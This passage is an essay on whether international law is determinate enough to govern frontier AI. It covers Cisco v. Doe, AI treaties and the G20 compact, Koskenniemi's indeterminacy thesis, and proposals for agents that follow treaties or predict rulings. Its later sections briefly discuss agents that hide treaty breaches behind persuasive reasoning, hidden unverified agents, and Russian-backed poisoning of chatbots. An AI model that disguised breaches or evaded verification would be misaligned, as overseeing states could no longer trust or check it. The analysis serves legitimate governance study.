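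### *Cisco v. Doe*

The plaintiffs in the 2026 case were followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China outlawed in 1999. They alleged that Cisco Systems, an American maker of networking equipment, designed and built much of the "Golden Shield", a system the Chinese authorities used to track Falun Gong followers online, whom they then arrested and tortured. According to the complaint, Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build the system, Cisco won the work from 2001 onwards by promising in its marketing to serve the campaign against the movement, and its engineers in California kept upgrading the system. Officials allegedly used the stored information, including details about relatives, to make detainees renounce their beliefs. No court has tested these claims. The case arose from a motion to dismiss, so the judges had to assume they were true.

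The case is probably the closest American precedent for a frontier developer selling a capable system to a government that uses it against its own citizens, though it did not involve a frontier model. Such a sale is one of the likelier ways a frontier developer could become involved in serious abuses.

The plaintiffs sued in 2011. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court revived most of it in 2023, holding that liability for aiding and abetting was definite and universal enough to pass *Sosa*'s first step. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed on 23 June 2026 by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that suits of this kind almost always touch on foreign policy, since even a case against an American company requires a court to examine what a foreign government did. She also wrote that the power to create rights to sue belongs to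 Congress, which can better weigh the consequences. Since 2004 the Court had come to hold, in other areas of law, that a single sound reason to leave the matter to Congress is enough to stop a court from creating a remedy. Barrett concluded that there would always be such a reason here, so the class of new claims that *Sosa* had left open was "a null set".

One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, in which Congress did create a right to sue anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. The Court held that the Act does not cover people who merely help the torturer. Eight justices agreed with that result, including two of the three who dissented on the older statute.

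Sotomayor's dissent is the better source on whether the norms were definite. The plaintiffs invoked seven, including the bans on torture, forced labour and crimes against humanity. She regarded *Sosa*'s first step as satisfied, but Cisco had not disputed that all seven were specific, universal and obligatory, or that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting. On foreign policy, she noted that Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and that China, which had objected to an earlier lawsuit, had filed nothing in this one. She also asked why judges may allow suits over Blackstone's three offences and no others. In the 1790s Thomas Jefferson and two attorneys general thought the statute covered slave raids and plunder, which are not on Blackstone's list.

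Barrett replied in a footnote that lawyers in 1789 understood courts to have "found or discovered" those three wrongs, so the three are no evidence that Congress gave courts a power to create new ones. She added that they were the only claims under the statute that the Supreme Court had ever specifically mentioned, and that some people might have relied on them. This position is uncomfortable on either theory of law. It leaves unclear why judges may keep three rights to sue that Congress never enacted, if judges make law, or why they had to stop looking for others in 1789, if they find it.

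The decision still leaves much of the law in place. The majority did not hold that any of the seven norms was invalid, vague or inapplicable to companies. A government that tortures people still violates international law. Congress can still create a right to sue, and the Constitution expressly lets it "define and punish" offences against the law of nations. The 1991 act still covers torturers and those who order torture. Ordinary claims under national law, such as negligence, never depended on the 1789 statute.

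The majority said only that it was not revisiting *Sosa*'s assumption that people can sue over the three historic wrongs. Almost immediately, three Iraqis who had won a judgment against an American contractor over abuse in a military prison in Iraq argued that torture is close enough to piracy for their claim to survive. In a July 2026 brief, the contractor, CACI Premier Technology (2026), answered that a claim must now be piracy, not merely resemble it, and that even the three survive only "perhaps". The company's reading seems to fit the majority's wording better. Of the three wrongs, only violating the rights of ambassadors has any obvious application to AI, for example if an agent broke into an embassy's files, and a court would first have to accept that the eighteenth-century wrong extends that far.

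The case therefore does not prove that international norms are too vague for judging technology companies. But the plaintiffs' side can also overstate its position, because American appeals courts that accepted liability for aiding and abetting disagreed about what the helper must have in mind. The Second Circuit required a purpose of furthering the abuse in a 2009 case against the oil company Talisman, while the Ninth Circuit later held that knowingly assisting was enough. Suppose a company sells a frontier model to a police ministry, knowing that the ministry will use it to find dissidents and torture them, but caring only about the fee. The company would be liable under the Ninth Circuit's test but not the Second Circuit's. The ban on torture is as settled as any norm in international law, but courts can still disagree about whether this supplier is liable for helping to violate it.

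### What governments have made for AI

To compare the existing instruments, suppose a company releases an agent without testing whether it can break into computers, and the agent then does so.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which is not yet in force, comes closest to addressing this. Each party must have measures for identifying and preventing AI risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and these must require testing before first use "where appropriate". If the agent threatened any of those values, a party with no such measures would be in breach. A party that had decided testing was inappropriate for this kind of agent would have a defence, and the company itself would not have violated the treaty. The article on bans is even looser. It only requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, so a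 party can comply without banning anything.

The negotiators accepted much of this vagueness to reach agreement. Early drafts covered private companies directly and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of decisions, but the negotiators dropped both in 2023. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention*, a barristers' commentary, finds that the final text is mostly encouragement and contains few precisely drawn rights. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, thinks the principles-based approach makes the treaty robust but expects the treaty's exemptions, especially the one for most private-sector activity, to limit its effect.

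The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It has the form of binding law, but so far it works mainly as a signal. A government that signs gains some reputation without having to change its laws yet. Signing has one legal effect, since the general law of treaties forbids a signatory from defeating a treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies. But a signatory can end that duty by making clear that it will not join, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court.

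The convention could become more definite if it enters into force. A conference of its parties could then recommend interpretations and help to settle disputes amicably, and each party would have to report within two years on what it has done. The conference would not be a court, and its recommendations would not be binding.

The UN General Assembly has reached wider agreement, but its texts have less legal force. In March 2024 it adopted a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. The resolution calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. In July 2024 it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, also without a vote. That December it adopted a resolution on military AI, separate from the talks on autonomous weapons, despite opposition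 from Russia and North Korea. In the case of the untested agent, these texts support at most an argument that the risk was "undue". They are also weak evidence of customary international law, because they mostly encourage or call on states to act.

The newest proposal is the "Manchester Compact", which Andy Burnham hopes the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, will agree to during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office describes four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and they should be able to step in when it does not. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript published by the member of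 parliament Liam Byrne, adds that the experts might work inside the AI companies. In it, Burnham calls the four guardrails the start of a conversation.

Under the guardrail on independent checks, the untested agent would probably count as a failure if the experts had access and someone had defined which tests they should expect, but nobody has yet defined those tests. The compact also sets no time limit for being "quick to report". The same announcement describes a British cybersecurity bill that would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, a rule that two strangers would apply in the same way. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, so the compact may still gain specific numbers.

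Earlier international efforts give some reason for doubt. At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to work towards shared responsibility for AI risks, but binding regulation was not among the goals, according to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, reports that the language of rivalry never appears in connection with AI governance in 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024. Turobov takes this as evidence of real cooperation, and it may be. But the principles the G20 adopted in 2019 were explicitly non-binding, and governments can more easily keep up a friendly tone in a text that does not bind them.

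### Must dangerous conduct wait for a treaty?

One objection to this view is that the agreement may come too late or not at all. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the November 2027 summit. The AI Security Institute had just told him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. President Trump, whose country is home to several of the leading developers, has dismissed the need for international guardrails. According to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he posted in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. On the consent theory, a compact that the United States did not join would place no duty on it.

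Defenders of the theory can reply that national law can still judge conduct that no international norm covers, and the *Lotus* case makes this reply better than critics tend to allow. The Court let Turkey try a French officer for negligence on a French ship because the effects reached a Turkish one. By the same reasoning, if a foreign AI agent shuts down a country's hospitals, that country can apply its own criminal law to the people responsible without waiting for a treaty. The 1958 convention took this power away only for collisions and similar accidents at sea.

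But the Court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, and Turkey could arrest the officer only because his ship had come into port. An AI company with no staff or assets in the injured country may therefore be out of that country's reach. And if every affected country applies its own law, the same release may be a crime in one and legal in another, so each country would have its own standard rather than an international one.

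States can also act quickly when they are frightened. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours. By the end of September governments had adopted a convention requiring early notification of nuclear accidents, and it came into force a month later. The duty is fairly specific. A state must report the time, place and nature of an accident that could affect other countries, along with data on the release of radiation. A similar treaty for AI incidents seems feasible, and it would give real content to Burnham's second guardrail. But it took a disaster to get states to adopt the nuclear convention, and the new duty did not apply to that accident.

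The instruments made so far are also vague, and making them faster would not fix that. When governments ratify a treaty that requires testing "where appropriate", they settle who is bound but not how much testing the treaty requires. A government that wants to require little testing and one that wants to require a lot can both cite the same wording in support.

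## The view that legal argument can support either side

Martti Koskenniemi's *From Apology to Utopia* (1989) argues that a competent international lawyer can defend any course of action, even where the wording is clear, so he would not expect better drafting to end disagreements of this kind. Koskenniemi worked for almost twenty years as a legal adviser in Finland's foreign ministry. In the book's 2005 epilogue, he recalled being struck there by how legal argument followed strict forms yet left the political outcome open, which he said academic writing had missed.

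### Apology and utopia

Meier traces the argument to liberal political thought, which gave up on a moral order standing above everyone and had to justify authority without one. Applied to states, it goes roughly like this:

1. No state has to accept another's idea of what is good. States are therefore free and equal, and only their own agreement can justify a rule that binds them.
2. But a rule must also bind a state that would rather not comply, or it isn't law.
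3. The first requirement, which Koskenniemi calls concreteness, ties the law to what states do and want. If a lawyer insists on it consistently, the law ends up approving whatever states do. This is the "apology" of the title.
4. The second requirement, normativity, makes the law independent of what states do and want. If a lawyer insists on that consistently, the law becomes a morality whose content states never agreed on, which is the "utopia".
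5. Neither kind of argument can do without the other. A lawyer who relies on consent must explain why a state cannot simply withdraw it, and so needs a principle that does not itself rest on consent. A lawyer who relies on a principle of justice must explain how anyone knows what it requires, and so points to what states have accepted.
6. Every legal argument therefore has a weak side, and a competent opponent can always attack it there.

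The two views of law discussed so far fit this pattern rather well. If someone argues from precaution and the right to life that states already have a duty to regulate AI, a critic can call the duty utopian because governments never accepted it. If someone argues from the *Lotus* case that a state may host any developer it likes until it agrees otherwise, a critic can call that an apology for the states where developers are based.

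Koskenniemi thought that the ability of legal argument to support either side was central to making international law acceptable, presumably because governments with opposed aims can all use it. He did not regard this openness as a fault that lawyers could repair.

### More than vagueness

Hart thought uncertainty began at the edges of a word's meaning, but Koskenniemi's claim that legal argument can support either side applies even where the meaning is settled. Critical Legal Thinking's *Martti Koskenniemi* (2017) explains that the claim does not depend on ambiguous words and concerns how lawyers justify decisions more than how they reach them.

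Suppose a treaty forbids states to allow any training run (the computation that produces a new model) of more than 10²⁷ operations without a licence. The limit is precise, but if a company trains two models just under it and combines them, a lawyer can argue that the treaty's purpose covers the result. If a state allows an unlicensed run above the limit for a model that might find a vaccine during an epidemic, its lawyers can plead necessity, a recognised defence for a state that has no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. A judge cannot determine from the number alone when purpose or necessity should prevail over it.

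Koskenniemi drew on American critical legal scholars, who had made similar arguments about domestic law. Lawrence Solum (1987), in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*, criticised these scholars but described their techniques fairly. One technique was to find a counter-rule for every rule. In contract law, for example, a promise to pay more for the same work is not binding, because the person who makes it gets nothing new in return. But it may be binding if the judge finds that the parties implicitly cancelled the old contract and made a new one. Both rules are clear enough, but they cover almost the same facts.

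### Must a state license frontier training runs?

Take the norm "states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable harm from AI". No treaty contains these exact words, but they are close to the duty of due diligence. A country without frontier developers claims that a country with several of them has broken the norm, because it lets companies start frontier training runs without a licence. The claimant's best argument is something like this:

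1. The norm covers harm by private companies, so the host state cannot excuse itself by saying that the developers are not part of the government.
2. Serious harm is foreseeable. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and some of the new capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, are useful to criminals. That the next run will produce a model capable of grave harm is a forecast, though, and experts disagree about it.
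3. The state must act before training, because once a model exists, thieves can copy it and the company can use it internally without ever releasing it. This relies on a second contested forecast, that later safeguards would fail often enough to matter.
4. Licensing is an ordinary way to control dangerous activities. States license nuclear reactors, and the European Court of Human Rights has required licensing rules for dangerous activities. The comparison assumes that a training run is dangerous in the relevant sense, which is the same forecast again.
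5. The cost is reasonable given what could go wrong. Here the claimant relies on a contested value, since she treats a licence wrongly granted as a much worse mistake than one wrongly refused.

Counsel for the host state can accept the norm and agree that it covers companies. He would argue that it requires reasonable measures but lets the state choose them. He would point out that his government makes developers test their models before release, protect them from theft and pay for the damage they cause. He has to predict that these measures will work, and that prediction is as contestable as the claimant's prediction that they won't.

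He would add that a licence would achieve little, because an official would have to assess a model that does not exist yet. This argument also rests on a forecast, in this case about how much anyone can learn from the plans for a run and from smaller models. He would also argue that licensing would delay medical research and better defences against hackers, and would favour companies that can afford large legal departments. Whether those losses outweigh a small chance of catastrophe is a question of value. Finally, he would point out that few if any governments license training runs, so they evidently do not believe that the norm requires it.

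With this last point the two lawyers start to alternate in the way Koskenniemi described, without either making a legal mistake. The claimant replies that if government practice decided what was reasonable, governments could never break the norm as long as they were all equally careless. Counsel asks where her idea of a reasonable measure comes from, if not from governments. She cites the treaties and laws on reactors. He answers that states agreed to regulate reactors but have not agreed to regulate training runs in the same way.

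A judge who had to choose would need a view about how dangerous the next models will be and how much benefit is worth giving up for safety. Better evidence could settle some of the forecasts, though not the disagreement about values, so the structure of international law isn't the only reason the question is open. "Reasonable" is also a vague word, and Hart, too, would have expected trouble applying it. The example therefore supports the claim that argument can go either way on this norm, but not the stronger claim that it can do so even when a norm's words are clear.

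### Are open cases typical?

People rarely litigate when both sides can predict who will win, because the loser would only add legal costs to the loss. Court reports and textbooks therefore heavily overrepresent disputes in which each side has a good argument. *Legal Indeterminacy* (Leiter 1995) attributes the modern form of this idea to a 1984 article by George Priest and Benjamin Klein. Their version concerns whether people can predict the outcome for any reason, not only from the law. An outcome can be predictable on an open legal question because the jury is known to be prejudiced, or unpredictable on a clear one because the judge is erratic. So even a careful count of litigated cases would not show how often the law leaves the answer open.

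Leiter also warned against the opposite mistake of defending legal certainty with examples that nobody would ever litigate. Defenders liked to point out that they had not violated antitrust law by writing the first paragraph of an article. This is true, but it shows very little about whether antitrust law is determinate. It is equally unhelpful to observe that a state does not violate international law when a chatbot on its territory suggests a soup recipe to a foreigner.

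Selection works somewhat differently between states, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. A government that is sure to lose may therefore be able to stay out of court, though the Tehran embassy case, which was an easy one, reached the Court because earlier treaties had given it jurisdiction. There are also still hardly any international disputes about frontier AI, easy or hard. The selection argument is a good reason not to generalise from the licensing example to all AI conduct, but it doesn't resolve the licensing question.

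### Several answers excluded, several left

Solum replied more precisely by comparing the results a judge could reconcile with the legal materials to all imaginable results. The law is determinate in a given case if the materials allow exactly one result, and indeterminate if they allow every imaginable one. It is underdeterminate if they exclude some results but leave more than one. Vagueness is a property of a norm's wording, so a vague norm can still be determinate in a particular case, and a clearly worded one can leave the result open if an equally clear counter-rule applies.

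Meier recounts an example from David Kennedy, an American scholar who defended a thesis much like Koskenniemi's. Kennedy asked members of the US Army how many civilian deaths the law of war permits in an attack on one enemy fighter. They could not give a clear answer, but a corporal was sure that 25 women and children were too many for one Iraqi combatant. The norm therefore excluded some numbers of deaths even though it did not specify a maximum.

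The AI norm looks underdeterminate in the same way. A government that hosts frontier developers and takes no measures has no good argument that it complies, and a claimant has no good argument that the host state must guarantee that no harm occurs. Licensing, compulsory testing, liability for damage and many combinations of them lie between these extremes, and the norm does not determine which of these a state must adopt.

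Leiter thought that Solum made far too much of the distinction. If the law justifies more than one outcome, the judge still has to choose between them on some other ground. Anyone who worries about the legitimacy of that choice will not care that the law excluded a few other outcomes. This objection is strongest when the question has only two answers. If a court must decide whether a state is in breach for not licensing training runs, and the law allows either answer, then the law has excluded nothing that either party wanted. The distinction is more useful to a government designing its policy, which can at least learn which policies to avoid. In practice, much depends on how many governments fall between the extremes. Those that host frontier developers probably do at present, because they have some rules but no licensing.

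Solum also argued that people can disagree about why a rule is justified and still agree on what it requires. Lawyers argue for and against promissory estoppel, for instance, a doctrine that can make a promise binding because someone relied on it, but courts can still decide cases with it. Likewise, a natural lawyer and a positivist can agree that a state must not order an AI agent to shut down its neighbour's hospitals. So even if Koskenniemi is right that the foundations of international law are contradictory, it doesn't follow that every result is open. But Solum conceded that where judges use a rule's justification to apply it, disagreement about the justification makes the outcome less certain. Judges can hardly avoid doing this with "reasonable measures", so the argument is much stronger for the treaty with a numerical limit than for the general norm.

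### What other lawyers will accept

Koskenniemi accepted that the profession usually has a mainstream answer to a given problem and that the system is biased toward some results. He never claimed that outcomes were random. In the 2005 epilogue he called his critique "weak" in one respect, because international law works in practice and little seems to depend on its philosophical basis. Yet in *The politics of international law* (2009) he declared himself "as committed as ever" to indeterminacy. These positions are compatible because his thesis concerns what lawyers can justify, not what they will decide. Two lawyers might each be able to argue both sides of the licensing case and still both expect the court to reject the claim. If determinacy means that competent interpreters reach the same verdict, a norm can be determinate even if Koskenniemi's thesis is true.

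Meier began his research as a defender of the thesis but concluded that this concession defeated it. He imagined that Russia invades Kazakhstan and its ambassador then tells the Security Council that Russia is no longer bound by the UN Charter because it has withdrawn its consent. When the Kazakh ambassador cites the treaty rule that agreements must be kept, the Russian ambassador replies that Russia has withdrawn from that treaty too. Koskenniemi's method can continue this exchange indefinitely. But diplomats would wonder whether the Russian ambassador was joking, and for Meier that reaction settles what the law requires, because legal meaning depends on which arguments lawyers accept.

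A year after Meier's book appeared, Russia invaded Ukraine. The Russian government invoked the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, but the General Assembly deplored the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Koskenniemi could point out that Russia found a recognised legal form for its argument, and Meier could answer that very few governments accepted it. On whether norms can produce agreement, Meier seems to have the stronger argument, at least for conduct close to the central cases of a long-established rule.

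The surviving part of Koskenniemi's thesis concerns where the agreement comes from. He attributes it to "structural bias", the tendency of institutions to favour certain outcomes, usually those that preserve the status quo. Rajagopal, in *Martti Koskenniemi's From Apology to Utopia*, reports that Koskenniemi regarded this bias, especially against poorer countries, as the main political point of the book. If the licensing claim failed because judges were reluctant to require what few governments do, the result would be predictable, but countries without frontier developers could reasonably doubt that it was neutral.

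The bias can differ from one court to another. In *The Politics of Global Lawmaking* (Koskenniemi and Nouwen, 2021), a published conversation, Koskenniemi described legal practice as combining whatever texts and precedents are available to persuade a particular audience, and noted that trade law and cyber law serve different and often contradictory aims. A human rights court that already requires licences for dangerous activities might find the claimant's argument familiar. A trade tribunal might see the same licence mainly as a barrier to foreign software. Lawyers could then predict the result in each court quite well, but still not be able to say what the norm requires without knowing which court would hear the case.

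## The view that institutions supply the missing detail

On the institutional view, a norm becomes determinate once the parties have agreed who will interpret it and by what method, even if its wording and the reasons behind it leave some cases open. If the answer to a legal question depends on which court hears it, for example, states can at least choose the court in advance.

The International Court of Justice supplied the missing detail for one of its own rules. Article 41 of its Statute lets the Court "indicate" measures to protect the parties' rights while a case is pending, and lawyers disagreed for decades about whether such measures were binding. The English text says the measures "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, but the French "doivent être prises" is closer to a command. In March 1999 the Court told the United States to do everything in its power to delay the execution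 of Walter LaGrand, a German national, and Arizona executed him the same day. In *LaGrand* (2001) the Court noted that the two texts did not quite match, chose the meaning that best served the Statute's purpose, and held that such orders are binding. A competent lawyer could have argued either side before the judgment, but a lawyer who told a government afterwards that such an order was only advice would have been wrong about the law, although the government could still have ignored the order.

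### What an adjudicator would accept

Courts rule on few cases, often years after the event, while an AI agent may take thousands of actions a day. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, therefore proposed that AI systems learn to predict rulings. They define an action, whether real or planned, as respecting human rights if a designated adjudicator, such as a court, would rule that it does. States would agree on a convention that lists the protected rights and would designate the adjudicator. The adjudicator would rule on only a small minority of cases, and AI systems would drop any plan they predicted it would reject.

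The proposal covers only negative rights, meaning rights that protect people from interference, such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. It leaves out a right to health care, because it would make little sense to require every AI system to provide it. Bajgar and Horenovsky also set military systems aside.

The adjudicator would ask which rights are relevant, whether the AI system's conduct interferes with them, and whether the interference is justified. The last question is usually the hardest, because a court may limit most rights to protect other rights or the public interest. When free speech conflicts with privacy, for example, neither has automatic priority, and a court weighs them in each case. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect models to learn this weighing from human feedback, statutes and past judgments. The European Court of Human Rights alone has produced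 more than 60,000 judgments.

A court's final ruling is yes or no, but a model has to act on a probability. Bajgar and Horenovsky would therefore subtract a penalty for violating rights from the model's reward for doing its task. Suppose the task is worth at most R, and we will tolerate a probability p that the model violates a certain right. If the penalty is R/p, a plan that violates the right with probability q is worth at most R − q(R/p), or R(1 − q/p). This is negative whenever q is greater than p, so the model does better by doing nothing. With a maximum reward of 100 and a tolerance of one in 10,000, the penalty would be one million. (Bajgar and Horenovsky describe p as the probability that the model respects the right, but the formula only makes sense if p is the tolerated probability of a violation.)

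Even if an adjudicator ruled perfectly on every case, someone would still have to set p, the threshold for how sure an agent must be before it acts. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention road traffic, which kills about 1.3 people a year per 10,000 vehicles in the United States, as a rough guide to the risk that society accepts, and they think AI systems may be able to do far better.

### Is the definition circular?

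Suppose an agent that manages a hospital's appointments wants to read patients' private messages to find out who is likely to miss an appointment. By the definition, this violates the patients' right to privacy if the adjudicator would say that it does. But if the adjudicator applied the same definition, she would have to ask herself what she was going to decide, which wouldn't help her decide.

The convention lets Bajgar and Horenovsky avoid this circularity. The adjudicator applies the convention and earlier decisions, and only the AI system and its developers have to predict her rulings, much as a company's lawyer predicts a court's. So the definition can guide the systems it is meant for, but any determinacy it has comes from the judges. If two panels would decide the hospital case differently, the definition gives no answer until someone specifies the panel. Bajgar and Horenovsky concede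 that some issues may stay controversial and that decisions depend partly on who sits on the court.

The definition has a further problem if we take it literally. In *The Concept of Law*, Hart compared a court to the scorer in a game. The scorer's ruling is final, but he can still make a mistake, because he is supposed to apply a scoring rule. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer says, he could never be wrong, and it would be a different game. Under Bajgar and Horenovsky's definition, the adjudicator could never be wrong about human rights either. Yet they want to allow for moral progress by letting later decisions overrule obsolete ones, which is hard to call progress if the old decisions were right by definition. It would be safer to treat the adjudicator's rulings as the best available evidence of what the convention requires, and a developer could still train a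 model on them.

Another circularity could develop over time. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest that AI tools might later help the adjudicator keep up with more capable systems. If developers had trained those tools to predict the adjudicator's rulings, models learning from the rulings would partly be learning from other models' predictions. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) warn of a broader problem, that AI systems which help make the law governing them would in effect write their own rules without legitimate authority. One response they suggest is to limit AI's role in lawmaking and keep consequential legal decisions with humans. For the adjudicator, that would mean slower rulings.

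### Agents that refuse to breach a treaty

In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) apply a similar idea to agreements between states. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions but refuse any that would breach a named treaty. This could make governments' promises more credible. Two rivals might be willing to give up AI attacks on each other's power grids but not to let foreign inspectors look through their secret systems. If each could verify that the other's agents would refuse orders to launch such attacks, they would need fewer inspections.

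The treaty would bind the states, not the agents. The agents would use its text much as current models use the specifications that companies write for them. Maas and Olasunkanmi focus on agents that governments deploy and mostly leave companies' agents aside. They recommend that the treaty make clear that an agent's acts count as its state's own.

Before acting, the agent would look for provisions that its plan might breach and work out the plausible readings of each. If the text was unclear, it could turn to other international law or to a tribunal's rulings. It would then estimate the probability of a breach and refuse if that probability exceeded an acceptable level of legal risk, which the treaty or the tribunal might define. Someone has to choose that level, as with Bajgar and Horenovsky's p.

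The default method for reading the treaty is in Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). These articles also reflect custom, so they matter even for the United States, which never ratified the Convention. Suppose that a treaty forbids the parties to use AI agents to "disrupt" each other's hospital networks, and a government tells its agent to scan one for weaknesses without changing anything. The agent would go through roughly these steps:

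1. Under Article 31(1), it reads the words in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. A scan that changes nothing doesn't ordinarily "disrupt" a network. But if the preamble says that the parties want patients to be safe from cyberattacks, a scan that prepares for one is harder to defend.
2. Article 31(2) explains what counts as context, namely the rest of the text, including the preamble and annexes, and related agreements or documents that the parties accepted when they concluded the treaty. An annex might list unauthorised access as an example of disruption.
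3. Article 31(3) adds later agreements about interpretation, later practice that shows the parties agree on it, and other relevant rules of international law that apply between them. If both governments had openly scanned each other's hospitals for years without complaint, that would favour the narrow reading.
4. Under Article 31(4), a term has a special meaning if the parties intended one. A definition of "disrupt" might end the inquiry here.
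5. Article 32 allows the agent to consult the negotiating records and the circumstances in which the parties made the treaty. It may use them to confirm its reading, or to find one if the earlier steps leave the meaning unclear or lead to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. The records might show that the negotiators had considered a ban on scanning and rejected it.
6. Article 33 deals with treaties in several languages. The versions normally have equal authority, and the agent presumes that they mean the same. If it cannot remove a difference in any other way, it adopts the meaning that best reconciles them, given the treaty's purpose, much as the International Court did in *LaGrand*.

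Article 31 is not an algorithm, because it does not assign weights to its elements. The International Law Commission, which drafted the articles, intended it as a single combined operation. An agent that gave most weight to ordinary meaning might run the scan, and one that gave most weight to purpose might refuse, though both would have followed the Convention. The method does exclude some readings, since nobody could argue in good faith that the treaty allows an agent to shut the network down. In Solum's terms, the scanning case is underdeterminate.

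As an alternative, Maas and Olasunkanmi consider having the parties write their own rules of interpretation, which the Vienna Convention permits. A treaty could define terms that have no settled meaning, such as "self-replication", and require each party's agents to take account of how the other agents apply it. It could also create a tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. The tribunal could decide hypothetical cases as well as real incidents, so a government could find out whether scanning counts as disruption before any agent had to guess.

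States have set up such bodies before, including the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. The treaty that created the WTO reserved authoritative interpretation for its member states, but in practice the Appellate Body did much of the interpreting. The United States complained that the body had exceeded its powers and blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 it has had too few members to hear appeals. A tribunal can therefore supply determinate standards only while the parties tolerate it. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that their tribunal might likewise drift away from what the parties intended, and that states might then withdraw.

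### Where treaty-following agents could go wrong

Maas and Olasunkanmi judged the agents of 2025 too unreliable for the scheme. More capable models may remove some of the problems they describe, but several have little to do with capability.

The evidence that the Vienna Convention tells a treaty's interpreter to consult may be unavailable or false. Negotiating records are often scattered, and according to Maas and Olasunkanmi they are inaccessible for virtually all agreements sponsored by the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the first binding AI treaty. Evidence of later practice may be easy to find but false. The Pravda network, a collection of websites and social media accounts, published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day in what looked like an attempt to influence language models, and in later tests leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time.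 A government could use the same method to plant false evidence about how states apply a treaty. The parties could guard against this by making their AI agents rely only on authenticated records.

A greater threat to determinacy is that governments may not want neutral agents. A foreign ministry's lawyers often look for a defensible reading of a treaty that suits their government, rather than the best reading, as a judge would. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents with no regard for their interests, and accept that two states' agents might then interpret the same treaty differently. They hope the parties would overlook minor differences. But an agreed method was supposed to prevent such differences, and a tribunal can correct them only after someone notices them.

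The duty to consider other relevant rules of international law could also make an agent search a vast number of treaties and judgments before every decision. One solution Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest is for the agent to consult one other area of law at a time, possibly chosen at random, and stop when it finds guidance. This would save computing power but make its decisions less consistent, because an agent that started with human rights law and one that started with trade law might stop at different answers.

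It may also be impossible to tell whether an agent used the agreed method. Maas and Olasunkanmi report that a model's written reasoning often does not show how it reached its conclusion, and they worry that a very capable agent could justify a breach so skilfully that no human would spot the flaw. They note that the parties could instead test the agents until they were satisfied with the results. But the parties would then have agreed on outcomes rather than a method, and would know little about how the agents would behave in cases unlike the tests.

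Finally, each government would need to know that the other's agents follow the treaty, that they still do after every update, and that no other agents are running in a hidden data centre. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss checking whether anyone has altered a model, and having an independent agent randomly audit its legal judgments. Even honest agents could jointly breach the treaty while each judged its own step to be lawful.

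### Principles and precedents

Kolt and colleagues survey the wider field, which they call legal alignment. It includes designing AI systems to comply with the law, to interpret instructions as lawyers interpret rules, and to use legal structures such as the duties an agent owes a client. They accept that law is ambiguous, inconsistent and contested, but reply that this is true of any instructions in ordinary language, including those that AI companies now write for their models. Law at least has partial remedies, such as rules for making and changing rules, precedent, and accepted principles for interpreting texts.

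Kolt and colleagues give the example of a model whose standing instructions include "respect privacy". A user asks it to work out from public information who is behind an anonymous social media account. The instruction doesn't settle whether the model should help. A legally aligned model would look for earlier decisions in similar cases and consider the instruction's purpose. Kolt and colleagues don't say what it would conclude, and two such models could still disagree, but their disagreement would at least be about the same questions.

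O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, make the comparison with morality instead. Law-following AI means agents that refuse illegal orders and also refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They argue that law is a better constraint than morality because it has a small set of authoritative sources, tends to be more precise, and has established procedures for resolving disputes. (O'Keefe is also one of the authors of the legal alignment survey, so this isn't independent support.)

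The argument is reasonable for a country with working courts but weaker between states, since many of their disputes never reach a court that both sides accept. For international norms, the advantage in resolving disputes depends largely on states agreeing to use a court or creating a body like Maas and Olasunkanmi's tribunal. O'Keefe and colleagues also leave open whether an agent should follow the text of a law or its purpose, the choice that decided the scanning example. They doubt that agents should obey every law perfectly, because legislators often write rules without expecting perfect enforcement.

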